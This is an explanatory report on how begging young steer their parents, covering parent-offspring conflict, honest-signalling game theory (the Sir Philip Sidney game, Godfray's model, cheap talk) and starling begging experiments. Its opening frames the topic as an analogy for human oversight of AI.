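# Can a weaker party steer a stronger one by signalling? Begging young, their parents, and human oversight of AI

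## Why parents and their young disagree about care

Begging is any display by which dependent young solicit food or care. Nestlings gape and call, lambs bleat, and human babies cry. A begging animal usually cannot get the food itself and cannot force its parent to bring it, but parents often change what they do when the begging changes. Biologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how much power this gives the young. The broader question is whether a weaker party can direct a stronger one by signals alone when it can neither do the work itself nor force the other to do it.

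The same question now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, partly because the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. In this comparison, the AI is the parent and the human overseer, meaning a person who instructs, rates or corrects an AI system, is the offspring. Many other comparisons make the AI the child and people its parents. In this report, the offspring and the overseer are the signallers, and the parent and the AI are the receivers, who act on the signal or ignore it.

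### Relatedness

Begging is puzzling largely because parents and young don't always favour the same amount of care. Biologists explain this disagreement by relatedness, the chance that two relatives share a given gene by descent. A bird or mammal carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each of its young, so parent and child have a relatedness of one half.

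The relatedness of two young with the same mother depends on whether they also share a father. Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000) calculate it for two lambs in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* A rare gene in the first lamb is equally likely to have come from its mother or its father. If it came from the mother, the second lamb has it with probability ½. If it came from the father, the second lamb can have it only if they share that father, in which case the probability is also ½. If *s* is the probability that they share a father, their relatedness is ½(½ + *s*/2), or (1 + *s*)/4. This is ½ under strict monogamy (*s* = 1) and ¼ if the ewe never mates twice with the same ram (*s* = 0).

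These fractions matter because of a result that the British biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. He argued that natural selection leads animals to act as if they valued a relative's survival and reproduction at a fraction of their own, and that this fraction is their relatedness. "Value" and "favour" are shorthand in this literature. Lambs don't calculate these values, but according to the theory, genes that make them behave as if they did will leave more copies of themselves than genes that don't.

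### Trivers's argument and the weaning example

Robert Trivers (1943–2026), an American evolutionary biologist, applied Hamilton's result to the family in 1974. One further unit of care, such as another week of milk, raises a lamb's chance of survival by an amount *B* and lowers that of the lamb its mother will bear next year by an amount *C*. The mother is equally related to both, so she does best to keep nursing until *C* rises to equal *B*. The lamb counts itself in full and a full sibling at half, so it does best to keep drinking until *C* is twice *B*. If the next lamb will have a different father, the current lamb does best to continue until *C* is four times *B*.

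Recent models keep this structure. *Microchimerism as a source of information on future pregnancies* (2023) gives the offspring's net benefit as *b*(*x*) − *r*·*c*(*x*), where *x* is what the offspring takes from its mother and *r* is its relatedness to her later young. The more often a mother changes partners, the lower *r* is, and the more her present offspring gains by taking.

Trivers's main example was weaning. As a lamb grows it learns to graze, so each further week of milk helps it less. Each week also harms the mother's next lamb more, because nursing longer leaves her in worse condition when she gives birth again. The invented figures below show the effect of one more week of milk on survival, in percentage points, and assume that the two lambs are full siblings.

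| Age of lamb | Benefit to this lamb | Cost to the next lamb | Cost ÷ benefit | Mother favours | Lamb favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | nursing | nursing |
| Half-grown | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | weaning | nursing |
| Nearly independent | 1 | 5 | 5 | weaning | weaning |

A ewe and her newborn lamb agree that she should feed it, and once the lamb is nearly independent, they agree that she should stop. Parent-offspring conflict, in Trivers's sense, occurs in between, while the ratio of the mother's cost to the lamb's benefit is between one and two. A newborn's bleat can tell a willing mother when to feed, but a half-grown lamb's bleat has to get her to keep feeding after she would do better to stop.

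Behaviour around weaning fits this pattern. During the mating season, rhesus macaque infants start more of the contacts with their mothers than the mothers do, and the mothers end more of them. Contact is only a rough measure of how much milk an infant gets, though, because infants may also cling for warmth. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (2025) quotes Trivers's suggestion that mother and baby may conflict more strongly over the baby's weight before birth than over nursing afterwards.

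### Does the stronger party simply win?

Richard Alexander, an American zoologist, argued in a 1974 paper that parents would get their way when they and their young disagreed. The chapter *Parent Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* presents the paper as Alexander's first general theory of social evolution, with "parental manipulation" as its new idea.

Alexander argued that a gene that makes a young animal take more than suits its parent will also appear in that animal's own young, who will do the same to it, so in the long run the line carrying the gene leaves fewer descendants. He also argued that the parent can impose its decision because it is bigger and holds the food.

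Richard Dawkins answered the genetic argument in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He agreed that selfish young suffer this loss later, but argued that selection still favours selfishness as long as the gain to the young animal exceeds half the loss to its close relatives. The algebra in Bergstrom and Bergstrom shows why. Suppose that a rare gene makes first-born lambs nurse for longer, and that lambs can control the weaning age. Half the carriers are first-born and get the extra milk. The other half are second-born and lose milk to the gene only if their older sibling also carries it, which happens with a probability equal to their relatedness. The loss to second-born lambs therefore counts against the gene only in proportion to relatedness, and the gene spreads until weaning reaches the age that Trivers's reasoning gives for the lamb.

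Alexander conceded the point in a 1979 book, but only for the genetic argument. The argument from strength matters more when a weak signaller faces a strong receiver.

In economics, Gary Becker's "Rotten Kid Theorem", also from 1974, concerns a household head who is much richer than the children and gives to all of them. Even a selfish child then does best by raising the whole family's income, because the head decides how to share it. Later economists showed that the theorem depends on special assumptions, and that a child who can act before the parent may extract more than the parent would have chosen to give.

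Biologists identified two weaknesses in the argument from strength. Dawkins pointed out that a young animal may know how hungry it is while its parent has to guess, which gives the young an opening to lie. Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, proposed that the young can blackmail their parents: a chick that screams until it is fed may attract predators, so the parent must feed it or risk losing it. Observations of real nests partly support both sides, suggesting that parents can control the food while their young still have some influence. *Breeding Behavior, Nestling Growth, and Begging Behavior in the Plain Laughingthrush* (2023) reviews evidence that parent birds choose which nestling to feed, how much food to bring and where on the nest's edge to deliver it. It also reviews evidence that the young affect how the food is shared, mainly by competing with one another.

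### The lamb that would call wolves

Bergstrom and Bergstrom turned Zahavi's blackmail into a model to calculate who wins. In the model, ewes bear one lamb a year for at most two years. Each ewe inherits a rule of the form "offer milk until the lamb reaches age *x*". Each first-born lamb inherits a matching threat: if the ewe refuses milk before age *x*, the lamb will bleat until a predator comes and kills it.

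Without the threat, the ewe would wean at the age that gives her the most surviving young. If weaning then means losing the first lamb, she does better to give in. A rational ewe might still refuse, since a rational lamb would not get itself eaten over some milk. The paper gives the example of the economist Arthur Robson, who as a child threatened to hold his breath until his mother bought him an ice cream. She refused, and he survived. But the sheep in the model don't reason. Their genes commit them to their behaviour, so an inherited threat can work even where a calculated one would fail.

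Any weaning age between the mother's optimum and the lamb's can be stable if mutations change either the lambs' rule or the ewes' rule, one at a time. Suppose all ewes offer milk until a certain age in that range and all lambs demand it until then. A lamb that demands milk for longer is refused and dies, while a lamb that stops sooner gives up milk worth more to it than the discounted loss to its sibling. A ewe that refuses sooner loses her first-born, and a ewe that offers milk for longer moves further from her own optimum if her lamb accepts. No mutant does better than the rest, so the population stays at that age, and which age it settles at depends on where it started.

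The result changes if an animal's behaviour as a lamb and its behaviour as a mother are inherited together, as tends to happen when the genes for them are close together on a chromosome. In the extreme case, where these genes never separate, the mother's optimum is the only stable outcome. A gene that makes lambs accept whatever they get, and makes ewes wean at the age best for ewes, can then invade any population that weans at another age. While the gene is rare, ewes that carry it refuse the demands of their first-born, and the half of these lambs that lack the gene bleat until they die. These ewes may end up with fewer surviving young than their neighbours, but the gene still spreads because the lambs that die are the ones without it.

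In between, the outcome depends on *r*, the chance that the two genes separate in a generation. The docile combination can invade when (1 − *r*) times the number of surviving young at the mother's optimum exceeds the number at the current weaning age. If blackmail has left ewes with five per cent fewer surviving young than their best possible total, *r* must be below 0.05. For genes inherited independently, *r* is one half, so weaning at the mother's optimum would have to yield more than twice as many survivors as weaning at the current age.

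So Alexander's conclusion holds under close linkage and fails under loose linkage, in a deliberately simple model where the lamb's only form of protest is suicide. Two features of the model probably matter beyond sheep. The lamb never gets more than its own optimum, which already gives its sibling some weight, though less than the lamb gives itself. And the ewe gives way only because she loses something when the lamb dies, so a lamb in which she had no stake could not sway her by protesting.

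### Signals, cues and three tests of steering

Parents respond to cues from their young as well as to signals. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on others, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. A cue is a feature that others can use but that did not evolve for that purpose. For example, a wolf can tell from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch, which puts the deer at a disadvantage. A chick's gape is a signal, while its low weight is a cue that it cannot help giving.

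A parent that feeds its thinnest chick on sight may be looking after that chick very well, but the chick isn't steering the parent, because it would get the same food if it sat still and kept quiet. A signal steers the receiver when changing the signal changes the receiver's effort in the direction of the signaller's need. Need here means how much the signaller would gain from one more unit of that effort. Three tests follow from this definition and from the dispute over who wins.

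1. Does effort respond to the signal? The way to find out is to change the signal while the young animal's condition stays the same, for instance by playing recorded begging calls beside a nest and counting the parents' visits.
2. Does the effort go where need is greatest? Parents might work harder whenever the nest is noisy and still give the extra food to the strongest chick.
3. Who can switch the response off? A receiver may be able to ignore a signal at once and at no loss, or only at a heavy price, or only over many generations of selection.

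The bleating lamb passes the first test, because its demand sets the weaning age in a population where ewes yield to threats. It does badly on the second. Once nursing continues past the age that is best for the mother, a lamb not yet born would gain more from her reserves than the first-born gains from her milk, but the unborn lamb cannot call for them. The result on the third test is mixed. Any single ewe can stop nursing if she accepts the loss of her lamb, but a whole population stops yielding only if the right pair of genes arises and stays together.

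## When a cry for help can be believed

A lamb whose bleating might attract wolves gets its milk by a threat. Most begging isn't a threat, so a parent has reason to respond only if it learns something from the begging. It would help the parent to know how hungry a chick is, but parent-offspring conflict gives the chick a reason to exaggerate. If every chick begged as though it were starving, parents would do better to ignore begging, and chicks would then have no reason to beg.

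Biologists have mostly studied this problem with game theory. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither the signaller nor the receiver would gain by changing strategy alone. They then check whether the signal at that equilibrium is honest, meaning that its strength reflects the signaller's real state. In 1975 Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, that signals are honest only if producing them in itself reduces the signaller's fitness. Two models from 1991 formalised this idea for begging, but later work on both models has weakened the idea considerably.

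### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The Elizabethan statesman Sir Philip Sidney, lying wounded at the battle of Zutphen, is said to have given his water to another soldier, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". Maynard Smith turned this into a game in 1991. A donor holds something that will certainly save whoever uses it. The recipient is either needy or comfortable and knows which, but the donor doesn't. The recipient can signal or stay silent, and the donor then gives or keeps. In a nest, the donor is the parent, the recipient is a chick, and the water is a meal.

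The game has five quantities, all but one of them measured as changes in the chance of survival:

- Giving costs the donor *d*.
- A needy recipient gains *a* from the gift, and a comfortable one gains the smaller amount *b*.
- The signal costs the recipient *c*, whether or not the donor gives.
- The relatedness of the two players is *k*.

In the additive form of the game, each player's payoff is its own net gain plus *k* times the other's. A donor loses *d* by giving, while a needy relative gains *a* from the gift and a comfortable one gains *b*. The donor should therefore give to a needy relative if *ka* exceeds *d*, and refuse a comfortable one if *d* exceeds *kb*. A signal is useful to the donor only when both conditions hold, because otherwise the donor would treat both kinds of relative alike.

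Now suppose that the donor gives whenever it receives a signal and at no other time. A comfortable recipient that signals gains *b*, pays *c* and counts *k* times the donor's loss, which comes to *b* − *kd* − *c*. It does better to stay silent if *c* is greater than *b* − *kd*. By the same reasoning, a needy recipient does better to signal if *c* is less than *a* − *kd*. The signal is therefore honest when

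*b* − *kd* < *c* < *a* − *kd*.

For full siblings, or a parent and child, *k* = 0.5. Let *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.3. If a comfortable recipient would gain only *b* = 0.1, then *b* − *kd* is −0.05, and even a free signal is honest. The comfortable recipient keeps quiet because its gain is smaller than its relative's loss, even after relatedness discounts that loss to 0.15. If *b* = 0.4, a free signal fails, because a comfortable recipient gains a net 0.25 by lying. Signalling must then lower the sender's payoff by more than 0.25 to deter liars, but by less than 0.65, or the needy will stop doing it.

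With these values of *k* and *d*, the two sides disagree about whether a comfortable recipient should get the gift whenever *b* lies between 0.15 and 0.6. Below 0.15 neither wants the donor to give, and above 0.6 both do. This range is wider than in Trivers's weaning example because the donor here risks its own survival, which it counts in full, while the ewe was weighing one lamb against another.

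The Sir Philip Sidney game, which became the standard illustration of the handicap principle, also contains honest signals that don't lower the signaller's fitness. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that this result "fell out of the model" and that he hadn't thought about it before.

### Godfray's model of graded begging

In real nests, begging, hunger and the size of meals all vary by degree. In the same year the British biologist Charles Godfray published a model in which all three vary continuously. The letter *c* now stands for a chick's condition and *z* for the amount of food it gets.

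*One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) restates the model with Godfray's numbers. A chick in condition *c* gains 1 − exp(−*cz*) from *z* units of food. The gain rises steeply at first and then levels off, sooner for a chick in good condition. The parent loses 0.08 for each unit it hands over. The chick's relatedness is one half to both its parent and its later siblings.

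One more unit of food is worth *c* × exp(−*cz*) to the chick. The parent counts that gain at half and its own loss of 0.08 per unit in full, so it does best to stop feeding once the chick's gain falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.5, or 0.16. The chick counts its own gain in full and the parent's loss at half, so it does best to keep eating until its gain falls to 0.04. For a chick with *c* = 1, the best transfer is about 1.83 units for the parent and 3.22 for the chick.

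The parent can't see *c*, so it has to go by the begging. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, two economists, worked out in 1999 how much effort begging must take to be honest in this model. Suppose a chick spends 0.12 in begging effort for each extra unit of food. It already counts a loss of 0.04 per unit for the harm to its siblings, so its total loss is 0.16 per unit, the same as the parent's. The chick then does best to ask for exactly what the parent would want to give it.

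In general, what a chick loses by begging equals the parent's loss multiplied by a factor that depends only on relatedness. This factor is one divided by the parent's relatedness to the chick, minus the chick's relatedness to later siblings, here 2 − ½ = 1.5. If the least needy chick in the population has *c* = 3 and loses nothing by begging, the formula gives the following figures.

| Condition (*c*) | Parent's best transfer | Chick's best transfer | Cost of honest begging |
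|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (least needy) | 0.98 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 3.22 | 0.10 |

The least needy chick could beg as hard as the chick with *c* = 1 and get 1.83 units of food instead of 0.98. The extra food alone would raise its own survival by about 0.049. Subtracting 0.034 for the parent's loss leaves a net gain of about 0.015. But begging that hard also carries a penalty of 0.10, so the chick would end up with a net loss of nearly 0.09.

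The penalty is 0.10, even though the lie is worth only 0.015, because the population also contains chicks in every condition between these two, and each could exaggerate a little. To deter all of these small exaggerations, the penalty has to rise by 0.12 for each unit of food along the whole scale, which adds up to 0.10 for the neediest chick in the table. If chicks came in only these two conditions, a smaller penalty would be enough.

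In this equilibrium, begging steers the parent, since needier chicks beg harder and get more food. But a chick never gets more than the parent would give if it knew the chick's condition, and a needy chick must give up some fitness to be believed.

In the model, the parent's best transfer grows as the chick's condition, *c*, worsens, but only until *c* falls to about 0.43. Below that it shrinks, because a very weak chick turns food into survival so poorly, and for a chick below 0.16 the parent does best to give nothing. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, point out that Godfray's analysis leaves out chicks with *c* below 0.5. Without that restriction, the weakest chicks would beg less than somewhat stronger ones, and a parent could no longer tell a chick's condition from its begging alone.

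### When silence is better for both sides

In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, but both may still be worse off than they would be in another equilibrium. In 1996 Miguel Rodríguez-Gironés, Peter Cotton and Alex Kacelnik found that Godfray's model has a second equilibrium, in which chicks don't beg and parents feed them without information about their need. They showed that parent and young can both do better in this equilibrium than with honest begging.

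The Sidney game has the same property. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997), Carl Bergstrom, who also co-wrote the lamb model, and Michael Lachmann start their analysis of the game from the least costly signal that a donor can believe. Its cost is *b* − *kd*, exactly what a comfortable recipient would gain by lying. This cost is the same however many recipients are needy, but the information is less valuable when nearly all of them are, because it then saves the donor little.

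With the earlier numbers and *b* = 0.4, the cheapest believable signal costs 0.25. If more than half of all recipients are needy, a donor without information does best to give every time. If fewer than half are needy, it does best never to give. Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas give these payoffs, each of which includes half of the relative's survival:

| Share of recipients that are needy | Silent equilibrium | Donor: honest signals | Donor: silence | Recipient: honest signals | Recipient: silence |
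|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never give | 1.210 | 1.220 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| 60% | always give | 1.165 | 1.200 | 1.10 | 1.35 |

When 60 per cent of recipients are needy, both sides do better if the donor always gives and nobody signals. When 40 per cent are needy, the recipient is better off with honest signals, but the donor would do slightly better under a rule of never giving. Feeding a needy relative brings the donor a net gain of 0.1 (it gains 0.4 and loses 0.3), but the donor also loses 0.125, which is half of what the relative loses by signalling. A single donor can't avoid that loss by refusing to give, because its relative has already signalled by the time the donor chooses.

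The same problem arises when there are more than two states. Bergstrom and Lachmann also examined a continuous version of the game by Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen, in which each player's chance of survival can take any value from 0 to 1. Honest signalling leaves both sides worse off than guesswork whenever relatedness is below about 0.82, as it is in nearly every real family. At a relatedness of one half, guesswork improves the donor's payoff by 0.031 compared with never giving, while honest signalling improves it by only 0.010.

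Such results make it harder to explain how costly honesty could have evolved. As Bergstrom told Quanta Magazine (2013), finding a stable strategy doesn't show "whether evolution can actually end up there". *Maynard Smith revisited*, a 2025 study, raises a similar doubt about learning. In its simulations, computer agents played the Sidney game repeatedly and adjusted their behaviour by trial and error. Within a certain range of payoffs, most of them settled on giving without a signal, an outcome in which the recipient doesn't steer the donor at all.

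### Partly honest signals

So far the signals have been either fully honest or absent. Much of the theory since the late 1990s concerns partly honest signals, and two kinds have received the most attention.

In a hybrid equilibrium, some signallers who are not in need lie, and donors respond to signals only some of the time. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) gives three conditions for this in the Sidney game. The donor must want to give only to the needy, the signal must be too small a burden to deter lying, and a donor that knows nothing about the signaller's need must prefer to keep what it has.

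Suppose *b* is still 0.4 but a chick loses only 0.1 by begging. Of twelve chicks in separate nests, three are needy and nine are comfortable. At the hybrid equilibrium, all three needy chicks beg, and so do three of the comfortable ones. Half of the begging chicks are therefore needy, so feeding one is worth 0.3 to the parent on average, exactly what the parent gives up by providing the meal. Parents feed a begging chick 40 per cent of the time. A meal is a net gain of 0.25 to a comfortable chick, so begging brings it 0.1 on average, exactly what it loses by begging, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

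If a larger share of comfortable chicks lied, parents would do better to refuse, and lying would no longer benefit the chicks. If fewer lied, parents would do better to respond more often, and lying would benefit them again. In Kane and Zollman's equations, populations circle around the equilibrium without settling exactly on it. Begging still carries some information throughout. In the example, a needy chick gets a meal 40 per cent of the time and a comfortable one about 13 per cent, though the parent still makes many mistakes, both refusing needy chicks and feeding comfortable ones.

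Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger argued in 2013 that evolution can reach such partial honesty more easily than full honesty. Kane and Zollman tested this by drawing 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which costly honest signalling was an equilibrium, and starting each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest signalling. Hybrid equilibria evolved considerably more often in the games that allowed them. When Kane and Zollman gave chicks a choice between a high-cost signal and a low-cost one, the populations ended in a hybrid equilibrium far more often than in full honesty or silence. They drew the costs and benefits evenly from all permitted values, but the values in real nests may be distributed differently, so the simulations are better evidence of how easily each outcome can arise than of how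 common it is in nature.

In pooling, the other kind of partial honesty, signallers in several states always send the same signal, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, give the example of chicks that are desperate, needy or healthy. If the desperate and the needy beg alike and the healthy stay quiet, parents can pick out the healthy chicks but can't rank the rest. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido consider pooling a better description of the starlings they studied than a finely graded signal.

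Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 1998 that signals between relatives can work without reducing the signaller's fitness if they are pooled, so that several levels of need share one signal. Pooling works because it removes the small lies. A chick that can exaggerate slightly will usually gain by it, but a chick that has to claim a much greater need than its own may take so much from its family that it doesn't benefit from lying.

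Godfray's numbers illustrate this. Suppose chicks come in only two conditions, *c* = 1 and *c* = 5. The stronger chick (*c* = 5) gets about 0.69 units of food if it is honest and 1.83 if it lies. The extra food would raise its survival by only 0.032, because it is nearly full already, and the parent's loss would count for 0.046 against that gain, so the chick does better to tell the truth even though the signal is free. The earlier calculation showed that a chick with *c* = 3 in its place would lie.

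By the same arithmetic, *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* concludes that honest, cost-free signalling is likely to be stable only if need varies so widely that the least needy chicks gain much less from extra food than the most needy. The paper suggests that this is more likely early in a chick's growth, when parents can more easily meet the demands of the whole brood.

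### Does honesty need a cost at all?

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) raised a more basic objection to the handicap principle in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. They argued that the cost of lying keeps a signal honest, and that honest signalling itself can be free. Their simplest example is a signal of quality that is free for anyone who signals up to their true level and lethal for anyone who signals above it. Everyone then signals honestly at no cost. The example is extreme, but they also constructed smooth cost functions with the same effect. Under one for Godfray's model, the cost of honest begging is less than 0.001.

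Lachmann and his co-authors give the example of male sparrows, whose black throat patch indicates fighting ability but takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can test a bird's strength by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose patch exaggerates it. Biologists dispute some of the evidence, but the example shows how receivers can punish lying themselves. The researchers therefore expected signals to be costly only where the two sides' interests differ and the receiver cannot verify the claim.

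When a signal is honest because producing it lowers the signaller's fitness, natural selection favours signallers that find a less harmful way to produce it, which can eventually make the signal unreliable. Penalties imposed by receivers don't have this weakness, since the signaller can't reduce them. But they work well only if receivers rarely make mistakes. A receiver that sometimes misreads honest signals will punish some honest signallers, so honest signalling lowers fitness again.

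Számadó and his co-authors extended the argument in 2019, using Godfray's model. Godfray had assumed that a given display costs every chick the same, and Nöldeke and Samuelson's formula depends on this. If the cost can vary with the chick's condition, there is a second solution, in which the cost of honest begging is proportional to what the chick gains from the food instead of what the parent loses. Any weighted combination of the two solutions also works if the weights add up to one, even if one of them is negative, so the model has infinitely many honest equilibria.

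The table below applies Számadó and colleagues' formula to the chicks from Godfray's model. Each row is a different honest equilibrium, but in all of them the needy chick (*c* = 1) gets 1.83 units of food and the well-fed chick (*c* = 3) gets 0.98. The last column gives the net result for the well-fed chick if it copies the needy chick's begging.

| Weight on Nöldeke and Samuelson's solution | Cost to the needy chick | Cost of the same begging to the well-fed chick | Well-fed chick's result if it lies |
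|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2.72 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.14 | 0.37 | −0.35 |

In the third row the needy chick loses nothing by begging, and in the fourth it would gain from begging even if it got no food. Begging stays honest in every row because a well-fed chick would always be worse off if it begged as if it were needy. Researchers therefore can't tell whether begging is honest by measuring how much effort honest chicks put into it. They would have to find out what would happen to a chick that begged more than its condition warranted, which is much harder to observe.

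The 2023 paper extended the result to a general class of signalling games, including ones in which costs multiply benefits instead of being subtracted from them, and concluded that the handicap principle "can be fully rejected". In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) propose to replace it with a theory of trade-offs, in which signals are honest when individuals in different states face different trade-offs between what they put into a signal and what they get out of it. If everyone faces the same trade-off, nothing stops a cheat from copying an honest signal. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* gives the example of animals that display more strongly when they are close to death. They have little future left to protect, so they lose little by exaggerating. *Condition-dependent trade-offs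 maintain honest signalling* (2022) compared the rival explanations directly in an experiment with human participants and, as its title indicates, favoured trade-offs.

The mathematical point seems secure, but it doesn't make Godfray's prediction wrong for every species. Lachmann and his co-authors accepted that the main cost of begging might be that it attracts predators. A hawk drawn by the noise is equally dangerous to a hungry chick and a full one. In that case the cost doesn't depend on condition, only the second row of the table applies, and honest graded begging has to be costly, as Godfray predicted. The dispute then depends on whether the cost varies with condition in real animals, and in 2019 Számadó and his co-authors found little evidence on this. Vitamin E supplements made yellow-legged gull chicks call more, which suggests that calling is less costly for chicks in good condition,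 but the supplements had no effect on begging in great tits.

The more general theory also predicts less, because it allows the cost of an honest signal to be positive, zero or negative, so no measured cost can be evidence against it. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their equations specify how costs must change close to the equilibrium, but not how intense the signal will be or which of the infinitely many equilibria a population will reach.

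Honest begging might also persist because it helps parents raise more chicks, a reason that has little to do with deterring liars. *Juvenile honest food solicitation and parental investment as a life history strategy* (Garay, Csiszár and colleagues, 2018) models nests in which parents give each item of food to a randomly chosen begging chick. In honest families only hungry chicks beg, so a chick that has just eaten drops out for a while and the food spreads more evenly. In selfish families every chick begs all the time. With 1,500 items of food and five chicks, each needing 280 items for a 50% chance of survival, a selfish family raises 4.45 chicks on average and the most honest families raise up to 4.72.

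When food is scarce, the advantage reverses, because an uneven distribution at least gets some chicks past the threshold. But the model assumes that all the chicks in a nest are the same type, so an honest chick never competes with a selfish sibling. It shows what a family gains from honesty, but not whether honest begging would persist if one chick in the nest cheated.

### How much can free messages convey?

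In all of these models, it matters how far apart the two sides' interests are. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had already formalized this in 1982, in a model where messages cost nothing and the receiver can't verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* later added a cost that grows with the size of the lie. When that cost is zero, its model reduces to theirs.

In the standard example, the signaller's need is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to supply effort equal to the need. The signaller wants its need plus *b*, where *b* now stands for the small gap between their preferences. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual effort and the effort it wants.

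Only a small set of vague messages can be honest here, such as "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a range of the scale. The receiver responds to each message with the effort that suits the middle of its range. Exact figures can't be honest because, if the receiver believed them, every signaller would add *b* to its own figure, and the receiver would learn to subtract it.

For this to be an equilibrium, a signaller exactly on the border between two stretches must be indifferent between the two messages. The effort it wants, its need plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two efforts on offer. A little algebra shows that each stretch must then be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* messages, the extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1 with some room left for the first stretch. So *N* messages are possible only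 if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a gap of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and fit, while four give 1.2 and don't. The three messages look like this:

| Message | Needs it covers | Receiver's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The message for high need is the vaguest, because signallers are tempted to exaggerate their need, and each message must cover a wider range of need than the one below it to make exaggeration unattractive. A signaller with a need of 0.5 and one with a need of 1 send the same message and get the same effort, which is more than the first wants and too little for the second. The receiver can identify low need fairly precisely, but it can't distinguish moderate need from an emergency.

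A smaller gap allows much finer communication. At a gap of 0.001, up to 22 distinct messages are possible. The number falls as the gap widens, and from 0.25 onwards not even two are possible. The receiver then can't learn anything about need from free messages, although both sides would still prefer more help for the needy than for the comfortable.

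## Starling nestlings: how much begging tells a parent, and what it costs

Several research teams have tested whether begging itself steers parents by playing recorded calls at nests where the chicks were no hungrier than before.

In *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care*, Meade, Nam and colleagues (2011) tested how long-tailed tit parents near Sheffield respond to begging calls. They hid earphones or a small speaker at each nest and counted feeds for about half an hour. Then, for another half hour, they played begging calls whenever one chosen parent came to feed without its partner. They tested 29 nests soon after hatching, then 23 and later 14 as the chicks grew. The chosen parent fed more often at all three ages, by roughly two to three and a half feeds an hour according to the fitted model.

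The partner usually fed more as well, although the researchers made sure it couldn't hear the recording. Partners sped up even in the middle of the nestling period, when the researchers had expected them to slow down because a visiting parent can see about four fifths of the brood and judge its hunger directly. Only mothers of newly hatched chicks didn't speed up. So begging can affect a parent that never hears it, probably because each parent treats the other's effort as evidence of what the brood needs.

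The effect may be brief. *Strategic adjustment of parental care in tree swallows* reports an experiment in Ontario and North Carolina in which mothers fed their chicks more during the first two hours of playback than on the day before, but not during the next four hours. The mothers may have learned to discount the recording, or the extra food may have quietened the real chicks.

### What a starling's posture reveals

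Parents might respond to begging without learning much from it. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured how much parents could learn in spotless starlings nesting in boxes in central Spain. They chose six-day-old chicks, which are growing at their fastest and get nearly all their food by begging because they can't yet do much to push one another aside.

In the field, they filmed 24 broods of four or five chicks for three hours in the early morning and recorded 934 feedings. A chick got food every 17 minutes on average, but the gaps ranged from three seconds to more than three hours. An observer scored the highest posture that each chick reached at each visit:

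- 0: no begging
- 1: gaping, with the neck bent and the body horizontal
- 2: gaping, with the neck extended and the body horizontal
- 3: gaping, with the body raised off the nest floor and leaning back
- 4: fully stretched, with the back vertical and sometimes the wings flapping

The laboratory trials used two chicks from each of 25 broods. The chicks learned to beg at a recording of a parent's feeding call, which was then played 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. This gave 298 displays to score, and 1,904 calls were analysed for pitch, length and timing.

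Begging was honest in the sense that hungrier chicks begged more. In the wild they begged sooner than their siblings and stretched higher, and in the laboratory they stretched higher and kept it up for longer. Other species show the same pattern, which appears in 32 of the 33 results on posture that Redondo and Parejo-Pulido collected from earlier work.

The laboratory figures also show how little a parent could infer from one display. The second column below gives the share of displays that included a full stretch. The other two columns apply Bayes' rule to those shares, assuming equal numbers of displays at each interval, so a parent would give each interval a one-in-three chance before seeing the display.

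| Time since last meal | Displays with a full stretch | Chance of this interval if the chick stretches fully | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 19% | 18% | 41% |
| 60 minutes | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| 90 minutes | 48% | 47% | 26% |

A chick is two and a half times as likely to stretch fully after 90 minutes as after 30. Yet a parent that sees a full stretch and guesses "90 minutes" will be wrong more than half the time. The parent also learns almost nothing about whether the interval was the middle one, because that probability stays close to one in three whatever the chick does.

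Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the answer. With three equally likely intervals, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Seeing whether the chick is fully stretched reduces it to 1.54 bits on average, a drop of about 3 per cent.

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido made the same kind of calculation for the wild broods. Posture removed 2.4 to 2.6 per cent of the uncertainty about time since feeding, the order in which chicks begged removed less than 1 per cent, and the two together removed 3.3 to 4.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives "less than 5%" for posture and calling, but the calculation used posture and begging order.

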